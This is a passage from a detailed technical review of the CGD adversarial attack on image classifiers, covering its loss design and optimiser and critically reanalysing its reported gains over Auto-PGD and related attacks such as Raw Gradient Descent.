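Overrunᵢ = max(x′ᵢ − uᵢ, 0) + max(lᵢ − x′ᵢ, 0).

At most one of the two parts can be positive, because a value can't be above its upper bound and below its lower bound. The boundary term adds up the squares:

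L_bnd = Σᵢ Overrunᵢ².

With ε = 8/255, a channel whose original value is 0.5 may rise to about 0.531. If it reaches 0.551, its overrun is 0.020 and it adds 0.0004 to L_bnd. A channel that goes from 0.99 to 1.01 changes by less than ε, but its overrun is 0.01 because its upper bound is 1. L_bnd therefore penalizes violations of both the distance limit and the pixel range.

Adding up the overruns of all channels avoids a problem Carlini and Wagner had in their own ℓ∞ attack. They first tried adding the ℓ∞ distance itself to the loss. Only the most altered channel then has a nonzero gradient, so a step that reduces it can let a second channel grow past it, and the next step reverses the two. The search oscillated between two poor solutions. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem with logits, because only the largest one counts, and the minimal difference loss also corrects it by summing.

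Carlini and Wagner solved it by penalising every channel whose change exceeds a threshold τ. Their formula is written for upward changes only. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) restates it with absolute values, which cover both directions:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0),

where f is the classification loss. The threshold starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth after each round in which all the changes stay below it. It takes 33 such reductions to get below 8/255, and every round is a complete optimisation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* searched over fixed values of c and τ instead, which was also expensive. Its CIFAR-10 grid had about 175 combinations with up to 2,000 iterations each, or some 350,000 iterations per image, and it used only 100 test images for this reason. These searches look for the smallest perturbation that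 works. CGD has a fixed ε and needs 100 iterations.

*CGDTest* (2023), a different method with a nearly identical name, penalises only the largest change. Its loss for this kind of attack contains the term max(‖x − x′‖∞ − 0.02, 0), which depends only on how far the most altered channel exceeds the limit of 0.02.

CGD also differs from Carlini and Wagner's attack in squaring the overrun. An unsquared penalty has the same slope however far the channel is outside its interval. If that slope is steeper than the classification loss's slope, the channel stops at its bound, much as it would under clipping, but if it is shallower, the penalty never stops the channel. The slope of a squared penalty is twice the overrun, so it is zero at the bound and grows with distance. A channel can therefore leave its interval a little, but it can't drift away indefinitely while the classification slope stays the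 same.

CGD uses a penalty even though its problem doesn't require one. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) explains that projection can enforce a fixed limit, whereas attacks looking for the closest adversarial example need a penalty because no simple projection can enforce a condition on the network's prediction. The paper also lists the usual drawbacks of penalties, which are slow convergence and a weight that is hard to choose. The best weight on the classification term differed between models, and adversarially trained ones often needed a higher value. Since CGD could avoid these drawbacks by using projection, any advantage it has must come from letting the search move outside the box.

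### How the two terms balance

The total loss is

w · L_cls + (1 − w) · L_bnd,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose that each unit of extra brightness lowers the classification loss by a constant amount g. As in the earlier one-channel example, the channel settles above its upper bound where the two slopes cancel, which here gives an overrun of

o = w·g / (2(1 − w)).

For g = 0.36, repeated halving of w gives these values. The limit ε is again 8 brightness levels.

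| Weight w | Overrun at balance | In brightness levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 5.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0095 | 2.4 |
| 0.025 | 0.0046 | 1.2 |
| 0.0125 | 0.0023 | 0.6 |
| 0.00625 | 0.0011 | 0.3 |

At w = 0.1, the channel settles almost two thirds of ε beyond its bound. Halving w cuts this overrun by a little more than half. No fixed weight above zero removes it completely, but rounding removes whatever is left if it is less than half a brightness level, because ε and the original pixel values are whole numbers of levels. In this example, halving w four times makes the overrun small enough.

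The attack removes any larger overrun by clipping the image, which undoes some of the search's progress. For the channel above at w = 0.1, clipping undoes 0.36 × 0.020 = 0.0072 of the improvement in classification loss. That is negligible for one channel, but a thousand such channels would add up to about 7.2, which could easily erase the target's lead.

With a steeper slope of g = 3.6, the overrun is 0.20, ten times as large, and clipping that one channel returns 0.72, a hundred times as much. Lin and colleagues observed that attacks became trapped with most channels inside their intervals and a few far outside, which they attributed to local minima of L_bnd. But L_bnd alone has no such minima, because each channel's penalty falls steadily towards its own interval whatever the other channels do. The traps must come from the sum of the two terms, in which a few steep channels can settle far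 outside their intervals.

The constant slope in this calculation applies only while a rival class is ahead of the target. Once the target leads, the minimal difference loss is flat, so only the boundary term changes the image. It pulls the channels back towards the box until a rival catches up, when the classification term takes effect again. A Carlini-Wagner loss without a floor would keep pulling the channels outwards to widen a lead the attacker doesn't need. The floor therefore matters more in CGD than in a projected attack, which stops as soon as the target leads on a valid image.

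The final clip moves any channel outside its interval back to its bound. Leaving the interval can therefore help only by changing the other channels' gradients, so that the search reaches a part of the box it would otherwise have missed.

### The algorithm in order

CGD begins by adding a random number between −1 and 1 to every channel and clipping the result to the permitted set. Most of these numbers are much larger than ε in magnitude, so clipping moves about 97% of the channels to one of their bounds when ε is 8/255. The search therefore starts close to a random corner of the box, whereas the random start that Mądry and colleagues use for PGD can be anywhere inside it. The algorithm sets w to 0.1, computes the bounds, and repeats the following steps.

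1. At each checkpoint, every 15 iterations, halve the threshold, which is the overrun that the algorithm tolerates before it changes w.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute L_cls, the overruns and L_bnd.
3. If the overrun of any channel exceeds the threshold, halve w.
4. Compute the gradient of the total loss.
5. In the first iteration, move every channel by ε against the sign of its gradient entry and clip. In all later iterations, take a step with the Adam optimiser and don't clip.
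6. Test a rounded and clipped copy of the image. If the network chooses the target class, return the copy and stop.

The first step depends only on the classification term, because the starting image lies in the permitted set, where L_bnd is flat. For example, a mid-grey channel that starts at its upper bound is kept there by clipping if the step would raise it, and returns to its original value if the step lowers it. After one iteration, nearly every channel is either at its original value or at the bound in the direction of its gradient step.

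Lin and colleagues describe a typical run in four stages. The image takes the large first step, moves towards the target class and possibly beyond the threshold, returns inside the threshold as w falls, and then approaches the box as the threshold shrinks. The algorithm does not explicitly switch between stages, and the attack can succeed in any of them. If the threshold starts large, w may not change for many iterations.

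### What Adam does with the gradient

Adam is an optimiser that researchers use widely for training networks. It keeps two running averages for each channel, one of the gradient entry and one of its square. The channel moves by

step size × average gradient / √(average squared gradient),

with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Lin and colleagues chose Adam partly to use the size of the gradient, which sign steps discard. They also saw sign steps carry images needlessly far across the boundary. But Adam discards much of the same information. A channel whose gradient entry is always 10 moves exactly as far as one whose entry is always 0.5, because Adam divides each entry by its own typical size. Adam does respond to changes in the gradient over time. With its usual settings, a channel whose entry alternates between +1 and −1 eventually moves by only about 5%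 of a full step each time. This damps the back-and-forth movement that traps plain PGD.

Using Adam may affect CGD's speed more than its strength. Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam in their own attack. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. Lin and colleagues accept that other optimisers may also be adequate for CGD.

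Carlini and Wagner also argue against clipping with an optimiser like Adam, because clipping changes the image without updating the momentum, which carries information from earlier steps into the next one. CGD does not clip Adam's steps from the second iteration on, so the momentum stays consistent with the changes to the image. Auto-PGD does clip, but limits the mismatch by calculating its momentum from successive clipped images.

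### Where clipping remains

Lin and colleagues' abstract contrasts CGD with attacks that meet the limit through "ad hoc post-processing techniques", such as projection or clipping. CGD still clips the random start, the result of the first step, and the copy it tests in every iteration. After the first step, it leaves only the image it carries forward unclipped.

The test matters most, because every successful image is a clipped copy. Suppose that after ten iterations many channels are several brightness levels outside their intervals, but the clipped copy fools the network. CGD returns the copy as a success, even though the unclipped image is still outside the permitted set. In that case clipping has enforced the limit, as in PGD, and the penalty has only influenced which point the attack clipped.

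Lin and colleagues argue that clipping hardly affects the logits once the image is very close to the boundary. This is most convincing late in a run, when the image may be so slightly outside the box that rounding brings it back in. They don't report how far outside the box the images were when attacks succeeded, so it is unclear how often CGD's loss kept them within the limit and how often the attack relied on clipping.

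### The threshold and the weight

L_bnd penalizes any overrun, however small. The threshold only determines when the algorithm shifts weight from classification to the boundary. Lin and colleagues chose its starting value separately for each network. It was 5ε for DSL+20, 8ε for SIE+20 (a label that covers two ImageNet networks), and 1.5ε for the six other CIFAR-10 networks.

The table shows the threshold in brightness levels for ε = 8/255, with checkpoints at iterations 15, 30 and so on.

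| Iterations | Start at 1.5ε | Start at 5ε | Start at 8ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 12 | 40 | 64 |
| 15–29 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 30–44 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 45–59 | 1.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 60–74 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 75–89 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 90–100 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 1 |

These thresholds are distances beyond the bound, so a threshold of 64 levels would let a mid-grey channel move 72 levels from its original value before w changed, nine times the limit that the final image must satisfy. If the threshold starts at 1.5ε, it drops below half a level at iteration 75. From then on, rounding alone would bring any image within the threshold into the permitted set. If it starts at 5ε or 8ε, this doesn't happen within 100 iterations at ε = 8/255, so clipping may still change the final image.

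On a network whose threshold starts at 1.5ε, the earlier channel with g = 0.36 settles 5.1 levels beyond its bound, which is within the threshold until iteration 30. The threshold then falls to 3 levels, so the algorithm halves w to 0.05 and the channel moves to 2.4 levels beyond the bound. The same happens at iterations 45, 60, 75 and 90. If one halving is enough each time, w ends at about 0.003 and the channel ends 0.14 levels beyond its bound.

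In practice w may fall faster, because the algorithm checks the threshold in every iteration and a channel may need several steps to come back inside. The algorithm halves w again in each iteration the channel spends outside, and never raises it. Since a single channel is enough to trigger this for the whole image, one unusually steep channel can weaken the classification term for all the others.

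Lowering w also slows the search inside the box. The boundary term has no slope there, so a channel's gradient comes only from the classification term and shrinks in proportion to w. Adam divides this gradient by an average that still includes the larger gradients from earlier iterations, so the steps shrink too. With Adam's usual settings and the five halvings just described, a channel that stays inside its interval and has a steady classification slope takes steps of about 8% of full size by iteration 100. CGD's step size therefore shrinks as a side effect of its weighting. Auto-PGD shrinks its step size by design, and some of CGD's strength could come from this effect rather than from the freedom to leave the box.

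Lin and colleagues found their settings by grid search. They tried starting thresholds from 0.5ε to 9ε, starting weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and intervals between checkpoints from 5 to 30 iterations. A starting weight of 0.1 and an interval of 15 iterations were best for every network, so only the starting threshold differed between networks.

One starting weight suits all the tested networks, which is a little surprising because the minimal difference loss depends on the scale of the logits. If one network's logits were ten times as large as another's, its classification slope would be ten times as steep and its overruns ten times as large at the same w. The networks may have logits of similar size, and the adjustments to w during the run may make the starting value less important.

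They defend tuning for each network by arguing that a white-box attacker can choose parameters for the model under attack. That is a fair description of the attacker, but the tuning also means that CGD needs more preparation than Auto-PGD.

### The untargeted variant

For untargeted attacks, CGD keeps the boundary term and replaces the classification term with

L_CW* = max(Z_y + 10⁻¹⁵ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ, 0).

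This is the amount by which the correct class leads its strongest rival, and it is zero once any wrong class overtakes the correct one. When Lin and colleagues introduce this variant, they write L_cls for the part of the loss that keeps the image within the limit, but that description fits L_bnd.

If the correct class has a logit of 3.0 and the others have 2.9, 2.0 and 1.0, the loss is 0.1. Minimising it lowers the correct class's logit and raises the highest of the others. Summing over all the other classes, as the minimal difference loss does, is unnecessary here because the attack needs only one of them to exceed the correct class. The class with the highest of the other logits may change between iterations, but the attack always lowers the correct class's logit.

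Lin and colleagues point out that Auto-PGD behaves identically whether it minimises L_CW* or maximises the ordinary untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss. The two losses differ only once the correct class no longer has the highest score, and by then the attack has succeeded. The choice of loss matters for CGD because its current image may fool the network from outside the box while the clipped copy does not. L_CW* is then flat and the boundary term pulls the image back, whereas the ordinary loss would keep pulling it outwards.

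## How much stronger is CGD, and which of its changes earns the gain?

In 2022, CGD was slightly stronger than every version of Auto-PGD that Lin and colleagues compared it with. In 12 of their 16 test settings, the new classification loss accounted for more of the improvement over earlier attacks than CGD's other changes combined. The experiments don't isolate the penalty's effect, because CGD also changes the optimiser and uses a threshold that the team chose separately for each network.

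### The networks and the attacks

Lin and colleagues attacked seven CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained. The CIFAR-10 networks ranked highly on RobustBench and were small enough for the team's 11 GB graphics cards. The experiments cover only defences from 2019 and 2020. The paper labels each network by its authors' initials and year. CRS+19, for example, is the Carmon2019 network on which Croce and Hein compared PGD with Auto-PGD.

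Lin and colleagues attacked the seven CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, the limit used to train them, and at 16/255. At each limit, they ran every attack on all 10,000 test images, with 20 random starts per image. They picked one random wrong class as the target for each image and kept it for all 20 starts.

The two ImageNet networks are versions of the same defence, SIE+20. One was trained with ε = 4/255 and the other with ε = 8/255, and each was attacked only at the limit used in its training. Each attack on these networks was run on 50,000 images, with five targets and five random starts per target.

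All attacks ran for 100 iterations, the default for Auto-PGD. Running Auto-PGD for longer would probably add little. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) raised the iterations from 100 to 200 for most of AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes Auto-PGD, and the success rate on its network rose by only 0.02%.

The experiments compared CGD with Auto-PGD using the cross-entropy, DLR, Carlini-Wagner and new minimal difference losses, but not with plain PGD. That omission would be serious if plain PGD were often the stronger attack, as Doldo and colleagues claim, but their figures are doubtful.

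### What the headline percentages measure

According to the paper's abstract, CGD is 0.9–4.2% more successful than state-of-the-art attacks on CIFAR-10 and 8.6–13.6% more successful on ImageNet. These gains are relative to the number of adversarial examples the baseline found. If Auto-PGD succeeds on 1,000 of 10,000 images and CGD on 1,030, the relative gain is 3%, but the success rate rises by 0.3 percentage points.

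The reported gains vary between versions of the paper by Lin and colleagues, and within it. An abstract on one author's website gives 1.5–4.2% for CIFAR-10 and 8.2–14.9% for ImageNet. The main text of the published version gives 1.2–5.1% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, measured against the best Auto-PGD with an earlier loss.

Readers can check these figures against tables in the paper's appendix. For each pair of attacks, the tables give the number of images on which one succeeded and the other failed, averaged over the random starts and rounded to whole images. On CRS+19 at 16/255, CGD succeeded on 91 images where Auto-PGD with the same loss failed, and failed on 57 where Auto-PGD succeeded, a net gain of 34 images in 10,000. The same subtraction works for any pair of attacks, although each result may be off by about one image because of rounding.

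Adding these differences to the paper's average count for the weakest attack gives a total for each attack. On DSL+20 at 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on about 6,094 images with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 6,261 with cross-entropy, and CGD on about 6,405. CGD's lead is 5.1% over the Carlini-Wagner loss but only 2.3% over cross-entropy. The 5.1% in the main text therefore seems to be measured against the Carlini-Wagner loss, even though cross-entropy was the best earlier loss on this network.

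CGD succeeded on 55 to 144 more images per 10,000 than the best earlier loss for each network at a limit of 16/255, and on 28 to 70 more at 8/255. The relative gain was larger at 8/255, about 2.3–3.6% compared with 1.1–2.8% at 16/255, because all the attacks succeed less often at the smaller limit. CGD itself succeeded on about 10–25% of images at 8/255, depending on the network, and on 41–64% at 16/255.

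### How much comes from the loss

Auto-PGD with the minimal difference loss differs from Auto-PGD with the best earlier loss only in the loss, so the new loss accounts for its entire lead. CGD also uses the new loss, and its lead over this version of Auto-PGD comes from its other changes. The table gives both leads in net images per 10,000, calculated from the rounded counts.

| Network | New loss, 8/255 | Rest of CGD, 8/255 | New loss, 16/255 | Rest of CGD, 16/255 |
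|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSL+20 | 11 | 59 | 110 | 34 |
| WRK20 | 30 | 22 | 88 | 49 |
| HLM19 | 35 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
| WZY+20 | 27 | 1 | 75 | 63 |
| SWM+20 | 29 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| CRS+19 | 28 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| WXW20 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 47 |

At 16/255, the new loss adds 62 images on average and the rest of CGD adds 39. The rest of CGD adds more than the loss does on CRS+19 and WXW20, and the same number on SWM+20. At 8/255, the limit these networks were trained for, the rest of CGD adds fewer than ten images on five of the seven networks, but 22 on WRK20 and 59 on DSL+20.

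Lin and colleagues report that CGD beats Auto-PGD by 0.3–1.3% when both use the same loss. The counts at 16/255 match this range, but those at 8/255 show a wider one, from 0.1% on WZY+20 to 2.4% on DSL+20.

This split counts the gain from the new loss first and the gain from the other changes second. The opposite order might divide the gain differently, but the paper has no targeted run of CGD with an earlier loss to test this.

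### A large percentage of very few successes

CGD's percentage gains are much larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, CGD was 11.0% better than Auto-PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss at ε = 4/255 and 13.6% better at 8/255, but in the overlap tables these gains amount to about 14 and 43 images out of 50,000.

The percentages and counts imply that Auto-PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss succeeded on only about 127 images at 4/255 and 316 at 8/255. CGD therefore raised the success rate from about 0.25% to 0.28% at the smaller limit, and from about 0.63% to 0.72% at the larger one. The network still resisted more than 99% of the attempts at both limits, so a relative gain of 11% is small in absolute terms.

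Success is rare partly because the team chose targets at random. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random target usually has little in common with the image. Lin and colleagues observed that "African crocodile", for example, is much easier to confuse with "American alligator" than with "thunder snake". Using similar classes as targets would probably raise success rates, and it might also change the relative gain.

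Nearly all of the ImageNet gain comes from the minimal difference loss. With it, Auto-PGD succeeded on 11 more images than with the Carlini-Wagner loss at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and on 38 more at 8/255. CGD added only 2 and 4 more. Those last two figures are small enough for rounding to matter, but even if they were doubled, the loss would still account for most of the gain.

Another figure in the paper lists 14 and 43 as the numbers of ImageNet images on which only CGD succeeded. That conflicts with the overlap tables, in which CGD succeeded on 5 and 13 images that Auto-PGD with the same loss missed. The figure's description may be wrong, because 14 and 43 match CGD's net lead over the Carlini-Wagner version.

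### What the significance tests cover

Lin and colleagues counted how often each attack succeeded on each image. The count could range from 0 to 20 on CIFAR-10, where each attack had 20 random starts, and from 0 to 25 on ImageNet. They compared two attacks with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by the size of the difference between the two counts and checks whether the differences favour one attack more than chance would explain.

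The team tested CGD in 16 settings, made up of seven CIFAR-10 networks at two limits each and the two ImageNet networks. To allow for this many tests, the team required a p-value below 0.05/16, or 0.003125. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to CGD if CGD were no better.

CGD beat Auto-PGD with the best earlier loss in all 16 settings, and the largest p-value was 0.00002. It beat Auto-PGD with the new minimal difference loss in 11 settings, and there was no significant difference in the other five (HLM19 at both limits, WZY+20 and SWM+20 at 8/255, and DSL+20 at 16/255). This is strong evidence that CGD as a whole improves on the earlier attacks, but the evidence that it improves on Auto-PGD when both use the new loss is less consistent.

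On ImageNet, CGD beats Auto-PGD with the same loss by only 2 images in 50,000, a statistically significant difference (p = 7 × 10⁻¹²). The advantage was consistent enough across 25 attempts per image to rule out chance, but it would barely change an estimate of the network's robustness.

The same net gain can also be significant on one network and not on another. At 16/255, CGD beat Auto-PGD with the same loss by 34 images on both DSL+20 and CRS+19, but the p-value was 0.09 on DSL+20 and 0.00001 on CRS+19. On DSL+20, CGD alone succeeded on 199 images and Auto-PGD alone on 165. On CRS+19, the numbers were 91 and 57. A lead of 34 is easier to explain by chance on DSL+20 because there were far more images on which only one attack succeeded.

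Lin and colleagues also report that at 16/255, CGD found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the same loss in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts. This shows that CGD's lead rarely depends on a lucky random start. It is weaker evidence that the lead would hold for other images, because the 20 sets for each network use the same images and targets. On DSL+20, CGD found more in at least 19 of the 20 sets, but the difference was not significant in the test that treats each image as a separate observation.

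### Running time

CGD took 11.4–18.8% less time than Auto-PGD for the same number of iterations. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, CGD took between 14.5 and 103.3 seconds for a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, while Auto-PGD with the minimal difference loss took between 17.5 and 116.7 seconds. For a batch of ten ImageNet images, CGD took 6.4 seconds and Auto-PGD took 7.8 seconds.

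Lin and colleagues don't explain why CGD is faster. Simpler arithmetic on the pixels can't account for much of the difference, because it would save about the same time on every CIFAR-10 network, but the saving ranged from 3 seconds on WRK20 to almost 16 on HLM19. Succeeding in fewer iterations can't explain it on ImageNet, where almost every attempt fails and runs for all 100 iterations. CGD probably saves time by running the network less often in each iteration, which may depend on how CGD and Auto-PGD were coded.

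In the time that Auto-PGD takes for 100 iterations, CGD could run for about 113 to 123. A comparison at equal iterations may therefore slightly understate what CGD can find in a given time. But these timings exclude the search for each network's starting threshold. Trying ten settings on a tenth of the test images takes as long as one full run, while CGD saves less than a fifth of a run. With the search included, CGD saves time only if the tester runs the attack many times on the same network.

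### What else could explain CGD's lead?

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to show which part matters. Lin and colleagues provide one for the loss by running it inside Auto-PGD. They provide none for the step from there to CGD, which changes at least four things:

- The loss penalises overrun, and the search stops clipping the image that it carries forward.
- The Adam optimiser replaces sign steps with momentum.
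- The starting threshold is different for different networks.
- The search starts near a random corner of the box, and its first step is ε instead of 2ε.

The choice of step can greatly change an attack's strength, even when the limit is handled the same way. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* tests 100-step PGD under an ℓ∞ limit with and without the sign function. The network kept 54% accuracy against sign steps and 65% against steps proportional to the gradient, so the attack was much weaker without the sign function. This 11-point difference is more than 17 times CGD's largest lead over Auto-PGD with the same loss, 0.63 points.

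This means that a change of optimiser could easily produce a difference as small as CGD's lead, in either direction. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), for example, improved Auto-PGD by replacing only its first two steps with updates based on the raw gradient, which lowered robust accuracy by between 0 and 0.33 points. Adam doesn't necessarily weaken CGD, because it rescales each channel's gradient and so behaves more like a sign step than a proportional one.

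PGD with Adam, an existing attack, would have been a suitable control. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) lists it among the state-of-the-art attacks and credits it to a 2018 paper by Uesato and colleagues. Running it with the minimal difference loss would have shown how much of the gain comes from Adam when clipping is kept. Lin and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, earlier ℓ∞ attacks used only the signs of the gradient, in some cases with momentum. They seem to have overlooked PGD with Adam, although they cite the 2018 paper for another purpose.

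CGD's steps also shrink as it lowers the weight on its classification term, and a better schedule of step sizes could plausibly account for its lead over Auto-PGD with the same loss. On the Carmon2019 network, that lead was 0.04 points at 8/255 and 0.34 at 16/255. Croce and Hein found a difference of 0.39 points on the same network between plain PGD and Auto-PGD, which differ mainly in step size control and momentum. Their test was untargeted, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

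Tuning gives CGD another advantage, unrelated to the penalty. Lin and colleagues tuned CGD for each network but left Auto-PGD's constants, such as the weight on its momentum, at their defaults, although a white-box attacker could tune those for each network too. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* instead tuned every attack it compared, to be as fair as possible.

DSL+20 is the only CIFAR-10 network for which the team chose a starting threshold of 5ε instead of 1.5ε. At 8/255, it is also the network on which CGD gained most over Auto-PGD with the same loss. The gain was 59 images, and no other network's exceeded 22. The larger threshold may explain this, but the pattern does not hold at 16/255, where the gain on DSL+20 was 34 images, slightly below the average.

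The grid search probably included a run on DSL+20 with the threshold of 1.5ε that suited the other networks. That result would have shown how much the choice of threshold matters, but the paper reports only the best settings. It also doesn't identify the images used for tuning. If they were the test images, the reported results would favour CGD slightly, because the setting that scored best on those images would have done so partly by chance.

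The team ruled out one possible cause of the gain, the way the attacks round images to whole brightness levels. They repeated the CIFAR-10 tests at 16/255 with an extra copy of each attacked image, rounded in the direction of the gradient's sign, and counted a success if either copy fooled the network. This took 8.9–13.1% more time, raised the success rate by at most 0.04% and did not change the attacks' ranking.

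### Untargeted attacks

The untargeted experiments compare CGD and Auto-PGD with the same loss, L_CW*, so the choice of loss can't explain the difference between them. Lin and colleagues attacked seven CIFAR-10 networks with five random starts each, for a total of 35 sets of attempts at each perturbation limit. CGD found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD in 28 sets at ε = 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255.

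On average, CGD found 0.3–2% more than the best of the other attacks. As in the targeted tests, its lead was most consistent at the largest limit. This suggests that CGD's changes other than the loss help with more than one kind of attack, but Adam or the thresholds could still explain the lead.

The evidence is also weaker than for targeted attacks. The five sets for each network use the same images, so the seven sets that CGD didn't win at 4/255 could all come from two networks. The paper reports no significance tests for these results. The team also didn't include Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the strongest earlier attack on DSL+20 in the targeted tests, so CGD's lead over the best existing untargeted attack on that network could be smaller than the paper suggests.

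### Later use

In its next paper on evasion attacks, *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023), the same team kept the minimal difference loss but ran it inside Auto-PGD instead of CGD. The team described Auto-PGD as the strongest available attack of its kind that doesn't require "model-specific tuning". The paper's traffic sign experiments used 1,000 networks, 100 for each combination of five architectures and two distances, so choosing a threshold for every network would have been impractical.

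That paper studies attackers who would accept any class in a chosen group. For example, someone trying to disrupt traffic might want a network to misread a speed limit sign as any sign that requires an immediate stop. One of the paper's new losses adapts the minimal difference loss to a group T:

L = Σᵢ∉T max(Zᵢ + 10⁻¹⁵ − maxₜ∈T Zₜ, 0).

The loss adds up the amounts by which logits outside the group exceed the group's highest logit, so it is zero when a class in the group has the highest logit overall. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit and a group of 50 classes, Auto-PGD with this loss took 5.06 seconds for a batch of ten images, compared with 280.89 seconds for attacking all 50 classes separately. Across the ImageNet tests, the paper's two new group losses had between 0.62 and 1.15 times the success rate of the separate attacks.

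The team found that the original loss, the minimal difference loss, can also help an attacker choose targets. Suppose several burglars must make a face recognition system mistake them for several bank employees, and can try any pairing of burglar and employee. The loss before an attack, or after one iteration, indicates which pairings are likely to succeed. In tests on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, where classes stood in for people, the best strategy needed 1.26–9.40% as many attempts as choosing pairings at random.

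These results show that the minimal difference loss is useful outside CGD, but they don't include a new comparison with older losses. Lin and colleagues cite their 2022 experiments as evidence that it outperforms the Carlini-Wagner loss and DLR, and they also use it in their baseline attacks.

There is no known independent test of CGD. Tel Aviv University's record of the 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues lists one citation in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The count is undated and may be incomplete, but it is not evidence that other researchers have adopted the attack.

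## Do other attacks gain by stepping outside the limit during the search?

Other attacks gain from stepping outside the limit during the search, but on leading image classifiers the gain is usually a few tenths of a percentage point. Raw Gradient Descent and the Constraint Relaxation Attack both let the search leave the limit without using CGD's penalty. The papers on these attacks also compare each one with a near-identical version that stays within the limit. Lin and colleagues did not make this comparison for CGD.

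### A hidden perturbation that the attack doesn't clip

*Rethinking PGD Attack* introduced Raw Gradient Descent (RGD) as a way to use the size of the gradient as well as its sign. RGD keeps a hidden perturbation δᵏ that may grow beyond ε, and a clipped copy pᵏ that may not. If g(p) is the gradient of the loss at the image x + p, the updates of RGD and two versions of PGD are:

- PGD: δᵏ⁺¹ = pᵏ + α · sign(g(pᵏ))
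- PGD without the sign: δᵏ⁺¹ = pᵏ + α · g(pᵏ)
- RGD: δᵏ⁺¹ = δᵏ + α · g(pᵏ)

All three compute the gradient at a clipped image, so RGD never runs the network on an image outside the limit. Only its running total, the hidden perturbation, goes outside. If the search starts from zero, this total is α times the sum of all the gradients so far. Researchers in optimisation call this scheme lazy projection.

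The difference appears when a channel's gradient reverses. The table shows one channel in brightness levels. ε is 8 levels and, for simplicity, the gradients are the same in both attacks.

| Step | α × gradient | PGD without the sign | RGD, hidden | RGD, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 | +5 | 8 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 19 | 8 |
| 4 | −6 | −4 | 13 | 8 |

PGD without the sign discards the 12 levels above the bound in step 1, so two weaker gradients in the opposite direction can move the channel past its original value. RGD keeps those levels, and the channel stays at its bound. With the same start and step size, the two attacks produce identical images until a gradient reverses in this way. Staying at the bound is better only if the strong early gradient was a better guide than the weaker later ones.

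### Why removing the sign fails on its own

The team compared the three attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, using seven steps.

| Attack | Robust accuracy after step 1 | After step 7 | Channels at a bound after step 7 | Average change in step 7, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.51% | 43.19% | 86.9% | 0.8 |
| PGD without the sign | 58.74% | 44.54% | 59.1% | 1.2 |
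| RGD | 55.65% | 42.88% | 70.6% | 0.4 |

*Rethinking PGD Attack* gives two reasons why PGD without the sign does worst. First, it leaves many channels too close to their original values. Second, clipping at every step discards the information about size that the raw gradient was supposed to add.

The paper supports the first reason with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The theorem puts an upper limit on how much the loss can rise in one step, and that limit depends on how much the perturbation changes. The team concludes that larger changes produce larger gains, but an upper limit shows only that a tiny change can't gain much. The measurements also count against this conclusion. In step 7, PGD without the sign made the largest changes and was the weakest attack, while RGD made the smallest and was the strongest. The second reason fits these results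 better.

Some of RGD's advantage comes from its step size. RGD and PGD without the sign both started from zero, so with the same step size their first steps would have been identical. The three-point difference after step 1 must therefore come from the step sizes, which the team tuned separately for each attack. This doesn't make the final comparison unfair, because each attack used the step size that suited it best. But it suggests that larger steps still work well when the search keeps the hidden perturbation.

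### A lead that shrinks with more steps

The main experiment covered 19 combinations of network and limit, again with seven steps. RGD was stronger than PGD without the sign in all 19, by 0.08 to 5.74 points of robust accuracy. It was stronger than ordinary PGD in 17 and equal in two, with a largest lead of 1.15 points. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, this lead averaged 0.15 points at ε = 8/255 and 0.45 at 16/255. PGD without the sign beat ordinary PGD in four of the 19 cases, so removing the sign isn't always harmful even without keeping a hidden perturbation.

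Seven steps is a small number for a test of robustness. The team compared attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps and found that RGD's lead over PGD shrank as the number of steps grew. They recommend RGD mainly for short attacks.

The same thing happened with the modified Auto-PGD whose first two steps are RGD steps. After those two steps, it led ordinary Auto-PGD by 0.60 to 3.03 points on 11 networks, but most of that lead was gone by the end. The largest lead shrank from 3.03 points to 0.05. RGD therefore seems to help mainly by reaching strong adversarial examples sooner, and less by finding ones that a longer search would miss. CGD runs for 100 iterations, so these results give little reason to expect that it would benefit much from stepping outside the limit during the search.

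RGD's adversarial examples fooled other networks more often than PGD's did. The team attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network for ten steps at ε = 8/255 and tried the results on a second undefended network with a different architecture. RGD's examples fooled the second network 79.66% of the time and PGD's 65.74%. On the network under attack, PGD was slightly better than RGD, at 98.76% against 98.22%, while PGD without the sign reached 78.99%. When the second network was adversarially trained, RGD's lead over PGD at this limit was less than 1.5 percentage points.

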